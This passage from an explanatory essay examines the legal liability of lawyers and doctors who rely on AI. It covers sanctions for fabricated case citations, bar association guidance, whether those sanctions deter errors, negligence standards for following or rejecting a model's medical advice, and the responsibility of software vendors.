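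Some of the harm falls on clients, who did nothing wrong. The Nebraska court removed the arguments attached to the fake cases, so the person appealing a criminal case lost them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case that the judge ended as a sanction. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found the errors.

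Britain has fewer known cases. The barrister Matthew Lee had collected 100 by late October, some of them only suspected, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). He classed 18% as involving lawyers and 64% as involving people who represented themselves.

### Guidance from bar associations

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) summarises lawyers' main duties under the opinion, which are to understand the risks of the tools, verify what they produce and supervise their use. The opinion also covers confidentiality, fees and what to tell clients. It requires a firm's managers to set clear policies on AI, but the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the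 task. This standard is as open-ended as the ACM's "extraordinary care", but it causes less trouble because everyone agrees that a cited case must exist.

On 31 October 2026 the New York State Bar Association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They include guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work, accuracy in court documents, and "agentic" systems that can act for a lawyer. Lawyers should not bill clients for time that AI saved or time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*.

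One guideline groups automated systems with nonlawyer staff and outside vendors, whom a lawyer must supervise. This avoids a problem in the general law, where nobody can be vicariously liable for a tool. If a lawyer has a duty to supervise the system, failing to do so is her own fault, so the software need not be treated as a wrongdoer.

The association's guidelines are advice, but New York's courts have issued a binding rule. According to Legal AI Governance's *New York*, lawyers have had to certify since 1 June 2026 that their filings contain no content fabricated by AI, though they do not have to disclose that they used AI. In May, Florida's supreme court added a similar duty to verify citations. Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that the Florida Bar proposed an advisory opinion in December under which AI agents should never take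 depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that needs a lawyer's own judgment.

### Whether sanctions have reduced the errors

The early record is discouraging. Vaquill counted four American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most came after both the publicity about *Mata* and the ABA's opinion. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that courts have increased penalties because lighter ones did not deter people, and describes sanctions as reactive and unevenly applied.

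The number of cases per quarter has recently begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had found only 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, though that number will probably rise as he finds more decisions.

Neither trend provides much evidence about sanctions, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. That number has probably grown quickly. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If use grew faster than errors, lawyers may have become more careful even as the number of errors rose.

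Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves helps show whether the threat of professional discipline works. Both groups can use the same chatbots, and a judge can penalise either, but only lawyers have a licence to lose. If the threat worked well, the lawyers' share of cases should have fallen. In October 2025 the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn counted 114 American cases involving lawyers and 160 involving self-represented people in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, so lawyers made up 42%. Vaquill's totals a year later imply about 473 further cases with lawyers and 725 with self-represented people, so lawyers made up 39% of the new cases. The two counts define the groups slightly differently, and lawyers may have adopted AI faster than the public, which would hide some deterrence, but a large effect would probably still have shown up.

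Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the recent fall. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It reports that citation errors did not decline consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version from mid-2024. But OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, and many assistants can now look up real cases before answering, so his explanation is plausible for 2026.

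Sanctions may also have little effect because the lawyers did not think they were taking a risk. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who wrongly believed that her AI platform was connected to Westlaw and that it checked its own citations. Fake cases appeared in eight filings. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in her sample were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Most American law firms are small anyway, but lawyers at small firms also have fewer colleagues to check a brief.

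The Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, offers a free service that detects fake cases by comparing citations with more than 18 million real ones. It cannot check whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for. Hicks also describes recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on rulings that another court had set aside. An opponent has little reason to complain about a needless concession, so it may never reach the disciplinary system that works for fake citations.

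### When a doctor may reject a model's advice

A doctor can't check a model's prediction as directly as a lawyer can look up a citation. If a model rates a patient as low risk for sepsis, the doctor can examine the patient and order tests, but she may not find out for hours whether the rating was right.

English courts judge doctors by a version of the customary care rule. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can reject an illogical custom. Judges also rely on guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the health service. A doctor who departs from guidance is not automatically negligent but should be able to explain why.

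In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Medical Law Review, 2026), Amelie Berz of the University of Oxford concludes that a doctor's refusal to defer to a machine that outperforms the average doctor is not in itself a breach of duty.

Her main reason is that a court judges one doctor's treatment of one patient, and an average may not apply to either. She cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors. The other 15% did at least as well as the AI groups, and the defendant might be one of them. Groups that combined people and AI were the most accurate because people and AI made different mistakes, an advantage that would disappear if doctors always deferred to the AI.

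Berz also worries about patients who are unlike those in the training data. A model can improve results overall while doing worse for a minority, and a duty to follow the model would require doctors to accept that tradeoff.

Her example of breast screening shows why a doctor should not take even an accurate test at face value. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but flags 9% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, it will flag nine of the ten who have cancer and about 89 of the 990 who do not. A woman with a positive result therefore has about a 9% chance of having cancer, not 90%. A doctor who tells her she almost certainly has cancer has misunderstood the test.

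Berz thinks a doctor can have a duty to follow a model's advice, but only if regulators have approved the tool, it suits the patient, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. A body such as NICE should also have endorsed the tool, though once doctors generally rely on it, professional custom could replace that endorsement.

| The doctor's decision | Probably reasonable | Probably a breach |
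|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice | NICE has endorsed the tool, and the other evidence fits | She uses the tool outside its purpose, or ignores symptoms that contradict it |
| Rejects the advice | She records a good reason, such as a patient unlike those the tool was designed for | The conditions for a duty are met, and she has only a vague unease about the machine |

Requiring endorsement is sensible, because a busy doctor cannot test a model herself, but requiring an explanation is harder to defend. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Methods for explaining complex models give only approximations, and Berz accepts that they can confuse doctors as well as help them. If a hospital has tested a tool on thousands of similar patients and found it much more accurate than its staff, a patient harmed by a doctor's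 refusal to use it could fairly ask why the missing explanation mattered. Some American scholars predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use clearly superior machines.

### Negligence by failing to use AI

According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce said in its legal statement of July 2026 that professionals could be negligent if they use AI inappropriately, choose an unsuitable model or fail to validate its output. They could also be negligent if they fail to use AI where a competent professional would have done so. *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* (Frank and Costa, 2026) describes this as an ordinary negligence principle applied to a new tool.

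The statement ties the duty to what competent professionals do. A doctor who ignores AI is fairly safe from liability while most of her colleagues do the same. She becomes exposed as they adopt it, or earlier if a court finds their reluctance illogical under *Bolitho*. For lawyers, the duty may first apply to checking citations. Once most firms run an automatic citation check before filing, a lawyer who skips it and cites a fake case will have neglected an easy precaution that her competitors take.

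### Users and makers

In law and medicine, the person who used the system answers for its mistakes, and courts can identify her much faster than the engineer behind a loan model. The concern is that she becomes a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human, who takes the blame for a system she did not control. A lawyer who cites a fake case is a poor example, because she could have caught the error by looking it up. A doctor who relies on a faulty score is a better one, because she cannot inspect the model or its training data.

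The makers of the tools seldom face consequences in these cases. Under Rule 11, a judge can sanction lawyers, their firms and the parties to a lawsuit, but not the company that supplied the software. Vaquill found that some 30 to 40 of the American cases involved products sold specifically to lawyers. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports Charlotin's finding that most of the main suppliers had exaggerated how well their products avoided invented material, and later backtracked. Pfefferkorn accepts that lawyers are responsible for every word they file, but thinks suppliers also have a duty not to oversell their products. A lawyer misled by such advertising could sue the supplier, though the software licence may limit what she can recover.

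Berz would move part of the burden from doctors to the institutions that design, approve and endorse medical AI. She argues that hospitals should keep records of what a system advised and how the doctor responded. Like the Taskforce, she thinks missing records could count against whoever should have kept them. She cites an English case in which an employer had failed to run the noise tests that would have shown whether a worker's hearing was at risk.

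Better records will not help a patient whose doctor carefully followed an approved tool that was wrong, because perhaps nobody was careless. For areas where nobody can realistically trace the fault, Berz suggests that Parliament could consider a scheme that compensates patients without proof of fault.
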